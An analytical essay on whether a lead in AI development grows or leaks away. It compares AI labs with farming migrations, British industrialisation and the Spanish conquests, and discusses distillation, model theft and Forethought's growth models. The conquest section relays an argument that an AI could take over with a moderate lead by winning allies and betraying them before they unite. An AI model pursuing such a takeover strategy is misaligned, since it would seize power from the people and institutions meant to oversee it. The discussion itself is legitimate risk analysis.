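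Hanson later suggested on Overcoming Bias that each transition happened because people had found better ways to spread innovations, such as language for foragers. For industry, he had pointed in 1998 to the growth of scientific journals, whose number had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, at a time when world output took around a century to double. If faster spreading is what speeds up growth, it would also explain the shrinking lead, because it helps rivals catch up.

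A commenter on the 2008 post pointed out why AI might break the pattern. Anyone can look over a fence at a farmer's crops, and an engineer can take a machine apart, but a company can keep its AI's code on its own servers and sell only the results. The next transition might also come from machines that do research in private, and then faster growth wouldn't require faster sharing.

### Farmers or farming?

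In the Near East, where farming began earliest, the idea of farming seems to have spread further than the people who first practised it. In *Late Pleistocene human genome suggests a local origin for the first farmers*, Feldman, Fernández-Domínguez and colleagues (2019) studied the DNA of a forager who lived in central Anatolia, in today's Turkey, long before anyone farmed there. They concluded that the region's first farmers probably descended from local people. *The spatiotemporal patterns of major human admixture events during the European Holocene* (2022) also found that most of these farmers' ancestry came from Anatolian foragers, with a smaller part related to early farmers in Iran.

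Early farmers elsewhere in the region were also largely local. Iosif Lazaridis and colleagues reported in 2016 that the early farmers of the Levant and western Iran were genetically very different from each other, and that each group descended mainly from earlier people in its own area. Foragers across the Near East were therefore not replaced, and must have learned to farm from their neighbours or worked it out for themselves. Hanson's estimate of 50% copying is too low for this region.

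The first farmers in Germany descended mostly from migrants. Archaeologists had long suspected that migrants carried farming through Anatolia to the Balkans and along the Mediterranean coasts. *Ancient Mitochondrial Genomes Reveal the Absence of Maternal Kinship in the Burials*, a 2019 study of people from the early farming town of Çatalhöyük, supports this route. *Ancient DNA from European Early Neolithic Farmers Reveals Their Near Eastern Affinities* (Haak, Balanovsky and colleagues, 2010) linked early farmers in central Europe to the Near East. Later studies of whole genomes found that the first farmers in Germany got only about a twentieth of their ancestry from European foragers. Farming took roughly 1,100 years, or 44 generations, to spread there from Greece. If the mixing was spread evenly over that time, fewer than one parent in 500 in each generation can have been a local forager.

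Over the next thousand years or more, forager ancestry rose to around a fifth or a quarter in many farming communities, so farmers must have kept taking in foragers. In the eastern Baltic region, foragers survived much longer and had hardly any Anatolian ancestry. But in most of Europe, the descendants of immigrant farmers greatly outnumbered those of the foragers.

Farming may not fully explain this. Zeng, Aw and Feldman (2018), in *Cultural hitchhiking and competition between patrilineal kin groups explain the post-Neolithic Y-chromosome*, point out that the Near Eastern ancestors of these farmers already outnumbered European foragers before they began farming. They also report that in Africa, South Asia and East Asia, people who farm or herd today have more ancestry from early farming populations than from foragers, so large migrations probably happened there too.

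About 5,000 years ago, a second group of migrants replaced many European farmers, as the farmers had replaced the foragers. These migrants were herders from the steppe, the grassland north of the Black and Caspian seas. Wolfgang Haak and colleagues estimated in 2015 that people of the Corded Ware culture in Germany had about three-quarters of their ancestry from such herders. In Britain, immigrants with steppe ancestry replaced about 90% of the gene pool within a few centuries of 2450 BC, according to a 2018 study led by Iñigo Olalde. Britain's first farmers had replaced nearly all of the island's foragers some 1,500 years earlier.

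The steppe herders were second movers. They descended mostly from foragers of eastern Europe and the Caucasus, and they kept sheep and cattle, which people in the Near East had domesticated thousands of years before. Their ancestors had copied herding from farmers and adapted it to the grassland. The first farmers' descendants kept their lead in northern Europe for a few thousand years, then lost most of their territory to these herders.

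"Half and half" might be a fair average for the world, but in most places the locals either took up farming themselves or largely disappeared. Hanson's explanation covers only part of this. Europe's foragers lived near farmers for centuries and could have watched them sow and reap, yet few of their communities changed over in time. Copying farming meant getting seed and animals, giving up a way of life and defending fields against people who already had more children, so knowing a rival's methods is of limited use to a group without the means to adopt them.

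No farming people came close to taking over the world, however. People in China, Mexico, New Guinea and elsewhere started farming independently, some of them thousands of years after people in the Near East did. The first farmers' lead ended in those places because the people there discovered farming before the first farmers arrived.

### Britain's share of the industrial world

Britain's share of world manufacturing grew from about 4% in 1800 to 23% in 1880, then the largest of any country, but fell to 14% by 1913. The economic historian Paul Bairoch published these estimates in 1982. His estimates for China and India in 1800 are especially uncertain.

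| Share of world manufacturing | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 4% | 20% | 23% | 19% | 14% |
| United States | 1% | 7% | 15% | 24% | 32% |
| Germany | 4% | 5% | 9% | 13% | 15% |
| China | 33% | 20% | 13% | 6% | 4% |
| India | 20% | 9% | 3% | 2% | 1% |

Britain's share of the world's total economic output was smaller. Angus Maddison, another economic historian, put it at about 3% in 1700 and 9% in 1870, when about one in forty of the world's people lived there. Just after the First World War, the British Empire covered about a quarter of the world's land, but by then both the United States and Germany had overtaken Britain in manufacturing.

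Britain tried to keep its lead by law. It banned skilled workers from emigrating to practise their trades until 1824 and restricted machinery exports until 1843, but workers were harder to stop than machines. Samuel Slater, who had served an apprenticeship in an English cotton mill, memorised the designs and sailed to America in 1789. Within about a year he had water-powered spinning machines running in Rhode Island, some twenty years after Richard Arkwright patented the original in England. William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, was building textile machines in what is now Belgium by 1799.

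This supports Hanson's account of Britain and its closest competitors. But if we treat Western Europe and its settler offshoots as the first mover, its lead was much larger. Maddison's figures put average income in Western Europe at about twice China's in 1820 and ten times China's in 1950. India's weavers lost much of their market to British mills while Britain governed India. Historians disagree about how much of the gap was due to colonial rule, to wages too low to make machines profitable, or to a lack of coal and capital. Japan, which had no colonial ruler, began industrialising in earnest after 1868 and took about a century to catch up with much of Europe.

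The information leaked, but only some countries could use it at first. Britain's failure to outpace Germany made little difference to a country that fell behind.

The same relative growth would also bring a larger gain to a first mover that started out big. Britain's share of world output rose from 3% to 9%, which means the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's grew about 3.2-fold. A competitor that began with 30% and outgrew the rest by the same factor would end up with about 58%.

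### One father's line

The nearest thing to a single winner among later humans is genetic. A man inherits his Y chromosome from his father almost unchanged, so geneticists can trace lines of fathers and sons. In 2015, Monika Karmin and colleagues compared 125 Y chromosomes and found that very few male lines had survived from a period about 5,000 to 7,000 years ago. The number of men with descendants in the male line appeared to have fallen to about a twentieth of its previous level across much of Africa, Europe and Asia. DNA inherited only from mothers showed no such fall. At the low point there seemed to be 17 mothers for every father.

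Zeng and colleagues doubt that a few men fathered nearly all the children. That would be far more unequal than anything anthropologists have recorded. It also fits the dates badly, because male lines became more diverse again when chiefdoms and states appeared, even though inequality kept rising. The arrival of small groups of pioneering farmers doesn't fit the dates either, because male lines were least diverse one or two thousand years after farming began.

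They propose that men lived and fought alongside their male relatives, in clans that traced their descent to one forefather. When a clan lost a war, its Y chromosome could disappear. Women's DNA survived because they married into other clans or the winners took them in. Larger clans won more often and split into new ones, which spread their Y chromosomes further. Y chromosomes stopped disappearing this way once chiefs and kings suppressed feuds between clans.

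Zeng and colleagues tested the idea by simulating 60 generations of rival groups that fought, died out and split. When all the men in a group began with the same Y chromosome, many male lines soon died out and one or a few became dominant, even though the total number of men returned to the same level every generation. The pattern was different when each group began with a mixture of male lines.

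*Patrilineal segmentary systems provide a peaceful explanation for the post-Neolithic Y-chromosome bottleneck* (2024) argues that a shift to clans based on male descent could have reduced the number of male lines without war. If sons stay with their father's kin, clans split along family lines, and some clans have more children than others, the smaller lines gradually die out. Burials in Europe from this period support the shift in family structure, since men at the same site are often more closely related to each other than the women are, but they don't show which clans fought.

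The most famous male line supposedly began with Genghis Khan. In 2003 Tatiana Zerjal and colleagues found closely related Y chromosomes in about 8% of the men across a large part of Asia, which would be about 16 million men. They estimated that the line began in Mongolia about a thousand years ago and suggested that Genghis Khan and his male relatives had spread it. Nobody has found his body, so the link can't be checked against his DNA. In 2018 Lan-Hai Wei and colleagues analysed more complete sequences, dated the line to about 2,600 years ago and attributed it to ordinary Mongols.

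The older date makes the line's success less remarkable. To leave 16 million living descendants in the male line, each man would need about 1.7 surviving sons on average if the line began 800 years ago, but only 1.2 if it began 2,600 years ago.

A male line isn't a group that can rule anything, whoever founded it. Genghis Khan's grandsons were fighting one another for parts of his empire by the 1260s, and any grandson's success would have spread the same Y chromosome. The line doesn't preserve a founder's talents either. A man has 1,024 lines of descent from ten generations back, and his Y chromosome came down only one of them. In the simulation by Zeng and colleagues, the Y chromosomes that spread gave men no advantage but happened to belong to groups that survived.

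### Conquest by a few hundred men

Hanson told the Jane Street audience that one place had very rarely had a large enough technological advantage to take over anything like the world. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, answers this sort of argument with the examples of three expeditions that began with almost nothing and whose leaders did not have to outgrow an empire before defeating it.

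| | Hernán Cortés in Mexico | Francisco Pizarro in Peru | Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own forces | About 500 men in 1519 | 168 soldiers in 1532 | Usually about a thousand soldiers |
| Opponents | The Aztec empire, with several million people | The larger Inca empire | Richer states, some with more cannon than he had |
| Local help | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors in the final assault | Inca generals and puppet emperors | Allies recruited from local conflicts |
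| Disease | Smallpox broke out during the war | An epidemic and a civil war were under way | Not a factor |
| Result | Captured the capital in 1521 | Spanish control complete by 1572 | Held key ports by 1513 |

Kokotajlo thinks the invaders had better technology, but not by a wide margin. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's weapons and training could have conquered Mexico. The Spanish and Portuguese also had experience of this kind of war, and knew when to bargain and when to break their word. Cortés and Pizarro both took an emperor hostage and gave orders through him. The invaders succeeded despite fighting among themselves. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him. Kokotajlo concludes that an AI might take over with only a moderate lead over other AIs, provided it was good at choosing allies.

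Several readers objected that disease was the main reason the conquerors succeeded. Kokotajlo answered that smallpox reached the Aztec capital only after Cortés had held the emperor captive and fled the city, and that it killed his allies too. He accepted that disease mattered more later, when it left too few people to resist European settlers. Albuquerque succeeded without any epidemic. These points reasonably support the claim that disease wasn't always necessary, but epidemics had thrown the defenders into chaos in the two cases where a few hundred men brought down an empire.

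The technological gap in the Americas was also larger than Kokotajlo suggests. The two hemispheres had been almost completely separate for more than ten thousand years, and the Aztecs and Incas had never faced steel swords or cavalry. Invaders took less where the gap was narrower. Albuquerque held ports rather than empires, and his attack on Aden in 1513 failed, which left the Red Sea trade route open to his rivals.

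Cortés also had far more than 500 men when he won. About 1,000 Spaniards took part in the final assault, and at least 98% of his army was local. The Tlaxcalans, his most important allies, saw it as a war against their old enemy in which some useful foreigners took part. They discovered only afterwards that the foreigners meant to rule them too. The conquest still suggests that a group can take over without being stronger than everyone else combined. Such a group needs to be a partner the others can't do without, and then to betray them before they unite.

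Another reader asked why such takeovers don't happen all the time. He suggested that now international law and the most powerful states would punish anyone who tried, and that there may be less to gain. Neither restraint protected the Aztecs, who had no stronger power to call on.

Speed mattered too. Cortés began his final assault on the Aztec capital about two years after landing in Mexico, which gave the Aztecs little time to breed horses or learn to make steel. The Mapuche of southern Chile had more time. One of them, Lautaro, worked in the stables of the Spanish governor, Pedro de Valdivia, and learned how his cavalry fought. He escaped, taught his people what he had seen and led them to a victory in 1553 in which Valdivia died. The Mapuche soon had their own cavalry, and Spain never conquered most of their territory.

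## Whether a lead among AI developers grows or leaks away

AI developers have so far had time to copy whichever of them was ahead, as the Mapuche had time to copy the Spanish cavalry. OpenAI's GPT-4 remained the strongest language model for 352 days after its release in March 2023, but no later model has led for 100 days. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, counted 17 leading models between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median time in the lead of about seven weeks.

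The ranking comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 tests into a single score. Developers may publish only their best results, so Epoch AI also runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards.

The seven-week figure understates how long companies led, because it measures each model's lead rather than each company's. OpenAI's o1 overtook its own o1-mini in December 2024, for example, and together the two models led for more than six months. According to the scores published with that figure, OpenAI also led from April 2025 to June 2026, except for about three weeks after Google released Gemini 3 Pro.

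But OpenAI was rarely far ahead. Its GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, scored 161.3, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 less than seven weeks later. According to Epoch AI, the top score has been rising by 14 points a year, so the 0.3-point difference is about a week's progress. That difference is also much smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

By November 2026, which developer led depended on the ranking used. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on an index run by the firm Artificial Analysis. On Arena, where people compare anonymous answers and vote for the better one, Google had the top three places in the week of 16 to 22 November. The scores in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) imply that voters would prefer the first-placed model to the tenth about 54% of the time, and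 to Kimi K3, the highest-placed Chinese model at number 22, about 56% of the time. These votes show what people enjoy reading, so they could miss a large difference in performance on hard problems.

### How far behind the followers are

Followers are easier to compare with leaders when they release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download. Epoch AI has estimated how far these models trail the best closed ones in general ability, and has made a similar comparison between China and the United States. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, covers computer attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists newer estimates for particular skills.

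| Comparison | Lag | Period or date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test | January to May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Since 2023 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed models, computer attacks | 4 to 7 months | Open-weight models of April and June 2026 | AISI |
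| Open-weight and closed models, computer attacks | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed models, reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months | September 2026 | Epoch AI |

To get the first figure, Epoch AI found the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, and then the last date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. This test is generous because an open-weight model can pass it while probably still being slightly worse than the older model. If it has to score higher, the lag is six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points, or about seven months' progress at 14 points a year, so six months is probably a fairer estimate than four.

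AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. In 2025 AISI had measured lags of six to ten months, so the gap had narrowed.

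AISI warns that this doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that brought some of the largest jumps AISI has seen. Later results give little sign that open-weight models will catch up quickly. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 was better at cyberattacks than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder.

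All these estimates leave out models that only their developers can test. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) notes that Anthropic had not released Mythos, which seemed slightly better at cyberattacks than GPT-5.5. If a company keeps its best model for its own researchers, its real lead is longer than the published estimate. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers focus on improving public scores.

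Test scores might also exaggerate the gap because a small improvement can make a model useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used DeepSeek's much-publicised R1 for economically valuable work, but they think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes two kinds of lag. One is how long ago the leader was as good as the follower is now, and the other is how long the follower will take to match today's leader. The estimates above are all of the first kind. If a leader made an enormous leap tomorrow, this lag would barely change the next day, although catching up might take years.

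A steady lag also doesn't prove that anything is leaking, because two laboratories that never exchanged an idea would stay six months apart if they improved at the same speed. Better evidence of leaking is that followers have kept pace while using far less computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (another name for Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If such companies had to discover everything for themselves, they should have fallen further behind each year. Instead, Epoch AI puts the lag of open-weight models at about three months for 2023 to 2025 and four months for early 2026.

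### How rivals get hold of an advance

Publication has probably done the most to make AI projects alike. Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and nearly all leading language models since then have built on that design. Yudkowsky's comparison of AI projects with species was reasonable in 2011 but fits poorly now that so many projects share a published design.

Rivals can sometimes reproduce an advance without knowing its details. In his Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, a small team of academics who knew only the outline of its design had built a rival called RoseTTAFold. It scored about 80% on one measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other companies produced their own reasoning models within months.

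In such cases, the news that something can be done also leaks, which persuades other companies to invest in it. This is cultural learning, and genetic evolution has no equivalent, since chimpanzees don't evolve faster from seeing humans.

Copying still takes time. A company that understood a rival's method on the day of release might need three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving. MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on computing for experiments than for final training runs, so they evidently can't learn everything they need from other people's work.

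An open-weight release is like bacteria passing genes directly to bacteria that aren't their offspring. The recipient gets an exact copy of the finished model and doesn't need to understand how the developer made it, so the transfer is closer to inheritance than to learning. Human inheritance is a weaker comparison because people inherit genes only from their parents, while a thousand unrelated companies can download a model in one day.

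Open weights have lately helped leaders at least as much as followers, because the strongest models have been closed. Anthropic can examine the parameters of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, but Z.ai can't examine Claude's. The supply of open models depends on companies' plans. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open models in 2024, but Meta has since moved towards closed ones, and Alibaba keeps its best models closed. Baidu moved from closed models to open ones after DeepSeek's success.

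Distillation means training one AI model on another's outputs. It resembles cultural learning because the learner can observe the teacher's behavior but not the thinking behind it. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Google has also complained about distillation, and Fast Company Middle East mentions an allegation that someone prompted Google's Gemini model more than 100,000 times to learn how it works. The accusers have a commercial interest in keeping rivals out, and outsiders can't easily check their figures.

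Distillation can work, however. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples produced with R1 to train smaller models. On a set of competition mathematics problems, R1 scored 79.8%, a smaller model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Those examples contained about four billion tokens (words or parts of words). Ho calculates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

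Ho tentatively guesses that distillation lets a company get close to a leader's broad abilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. Distillation mainly helps followers catch up rather than overtake, and they still need to run their own expensive trial-and-error training to make a model good at reasoning.

People who change employers carry ideas with them, as people who moved between Ache bands did, and they also bring the skill to use them. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and three years later its Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's long lead. Meta hired many researchers from its rivals in 2025, and its Muse Spark of April 2026 scored about as well on Epoch AI's index as OpenAI's best model had four months earlier. Meta also had plenty of money and chips, so hiring doesn't fully explain that result.

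The movement of researchers can also strengthen a leader. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. Ho thinks this pay gap is partly why most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

Theft can resemble either learning or inheritance, depending on what is stolen. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages of confidential documents about the company's AI technology. Anyone who received the documents would still have had to learn from them. But someone who steals a model's parameters gets the model itself. In March 2023, a copy of Meta's LLaMA model appeared online about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers.

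A stolen model soon goes out of date if its owner keeps improving it. A theft therefore matters most just before a period of very fast progress, because the thief could start that period level with the leader. Transformer cited a leak involving Mythos as a sign that Anthropic's security was not good enough to protect dangerous capabilities.

### What keeps a lead from leaking

Computing power is the hardest advantage to copy, because two companies can't use the same chip at the same time. Farmland was similar, since Europe's foragers couldn't acquire it just by watching farmers.

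Ho argues that copying can make up for a shortage of computing power only if the company with less gains more from it than its rival. If both become twice as efficient, a tenfold gap in computing power is still tenfold. Leaders also learn from others, since they read academic papers and can study open-weight models. Ho cites an estimate that when other firms working on similar technology spend 10% more on research, a firm's market value rises by 2% to 3%. This benefit is real but seems unlikely to make up for having a tenth of the computing power.

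The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Britain's old ban on exporting machinery had the same purpose and failed partly because Samuel Slater could remember how to build a spinning machine. Nobody can rebuild an advanced chip factory from memory, so the modern restrictions may work better. But Chinese companies can smuggle chips or rent computers abroad, and their own suppliers may improve. Ho thinks the gap between American and Chinese models is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but is much less sure about later years. Tang Jie, who runs Zhipu AI, has said that the gap may already be widening.

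A company can also keep its best model to itself. Rivals can't distil a model whose outputs they never see, and they may not know what is possible. But withholding the model from everyone means giving up income that would pay for more computers, so a company may prefer a compromise. For example, OpenAI has limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. A company could also sell a weaker model while its own researchers use a stronger one.

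The leading American companies resemble neighbouring tribes, which learn quickly from one another. Their relationship with developers that have a tenth of their computing power is more like that of an industrial nation with neighbours who can read its books but can't get enough of its machines. Neither relationship looks much like the one between humans and chimpanzees.

### Whether a lead feeds itself

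This could change if AI made the leader's research much faster. Epoch AI looked for signs of such a speedup in the code for Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The share of working days on which contributors added code representing a very high level of effort rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later.

That is a large increase, but it doesn't mean research is four times as fast. Writing code is only part of the work, and the other 92% of days don't count towards this measure. If researchers spent two-fifths of their time on code and AI reduced that to nothing, they would work only about 1.7 times as fast.

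The top score on Epoch AI's index has risen in a straight line since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. This is faster than the earlier rate of 6 points a year, for models without reasoning. But progress hasn't kept speeding up since then, as it might have if AI were already accelerating research a great deal. This is only weak evidence against a feedback loop. Each point might be getting harder to gain, so the score could rise steadily even while research speeds up. The index also leaves out unreleased models, where any acceleration might appear first.

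For a lead to reinforce itself, the leader would also have to speed up more than its followers. Open-weight models have stayed roughly the same distance behind the leading models, which suggests this has not yet happened much. In April 2026, Ho thought AI's help with research was noticeable but not yet game-changing. He expected this to change within a few years, which could widen the gap between rich and poor developers even if their relative shares of computers stayed the same.

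Automation might also close some of the leaks, since a laboratory would have fewer staff for rivals to hire away and AIs might defend its computers better than people do.

### The Forethought models

In a 2025 paper for the research group Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson worked out when such a feedback loop would take off. They imagine AIs that do all the research to improve AI software, using a fixed stock of computers. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, but each further improvement is harder to find.

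The result depends on how many times the software's efficiency doubles whenever the total research effort so far doubles. If that number is more than one, each doubling of efficiency arrives sooner than the last, and if it is less than one, progress slows.

A later paper by Davidson and Tom Houlden used values between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. At 1.2, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the one before, so after ten doublings they come about three times as fast. At 0.7, also well within the range, each doubling takes about 35% longer. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress happening in one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten.

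If a leader enters this period three months before anyone else, its lead grows to about nine months of progress at today's pace if AI is advancing three times as fast as today, and to two and a half years if it is advancing ten times as fast.

The model's weakest assumption is that thinking can replace experiments. Ho notes that AI companies already use most of their computing for experiments rather than for training the models they release. A million AI researchers sharing computers that can run only a thousand experiments at a time would spend much of their time waiting.

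In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well researchers can make up for a lack of computing power. In one version of their analysis, researchers could do so easily, but in another, which accounted for the growing size of the most advanced experiments, they hardly could. Better researchers might learn more from each experiment, but nobody knows how much more. If computing power limits progress, the company with the most of it would still have an advantage, but that advantage would build on itself much more slowly.

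Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers a slower route to dominance, in which a country that led in AI might outgrow everyone else economically without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. The essay presents its conclusions as speculative and tentative.

To see what this would require, suppose the leading country starts with a quarter of world output, and the rest of the world follows the same growth path one year later. In the first example below, output doubles every year. In the second, growth speeds up each year, so output grows 2-fold in the first year, 4-fold in the second, 16-fold in the third and 256-fold in the fourth.

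| Years since the leader's boom began | Leader's share if output doubles every year | Leader's share if growth keeps speeding up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 40% | 57% |
| 3 | 40% | 84% |
| 4 | 40% | 99% |

With steady growth, the leader's share rises once and then stays constant. A leader that is never more than a year ahead can still take over, but only if growth keeps accelerating. These growth rates are invented, and the later ones are probably impossible, since mines, power stations and factories take time to build. For that to happen, growth would have to accelerate for long enough before such limits stopped it, and the followers would have to stay a year behind. If AI let them copy faster, the leader would gain less.

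As Forethought acknowledges, the essay also leaves aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader. This is a major omission, because countries that saw their share of the world economy collapsing would have strong reasons to act. They might not need force if they could withhold supplies the leader needs. American companies now depend on factories in Taiwan for their most advanced chips, and those factories depend on Dutch machines. Hanson argues that it is hard to displace people you depend on, which would apply here unless AI enabled the leader to replace these suppliers before they could respond.

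### Where AI differs from evolved lineages

Some differences between AI developers and human lineages could make one winner more likely, but nearly all of them could also help rivals.

| Difference | How it could widen a lead | How it could close one |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copying | A company can turn its best model into a million equally skilled workers | Anyone who obtains the parameters gets the same workers |
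| Deliberate design | A developer can put many interdependent improvements into one model and keep them secret | Rivals can aim directly at a result they have seen |
| Very short generations | Several rounds of improvement fit into a lead of a few months | A follower can soon replace a poor design |
| Rivals who see the race | The leader can hide its progress, or buy or sabotage its rivals | Rivals can spy, join forces or cut off supplies |
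| One owner with many copies | The copies can share what they learn and won't leave for a competitor | They may all miss an approach that an outsider tries |

A lag of four months between AI developers can span two or three generations of models. OpenAI released three successive leading models between December 2025 and April 2026 in its Pro series alone. Two or three human generations take 50 to 75 years. A gene with a 1% advantage would barely spread through a tribe in that time, but a new model can improve on the last one by far more than 1%.

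Exact copying also removes a limit that Pope emphasised, because one copy of a model could in principle pass on everything it learns to all the others. But the theft of a single file could undo much of this advantage, a risk that tribes never faced.

The ability to recognise the race early may matter most. Neanderthals could not have known that their numbers would fall for thousands of years, and the Tlaxcalans realised too late that their Spanish allies meant to rule them. AI developers and governments already watch one another's models, chips and staff. If they recognise a dangerous lead early enough, they can act against it while they still have something the leader needs. They may notice too late if the leader hides its best model or makes years' worth of progress in a few months.
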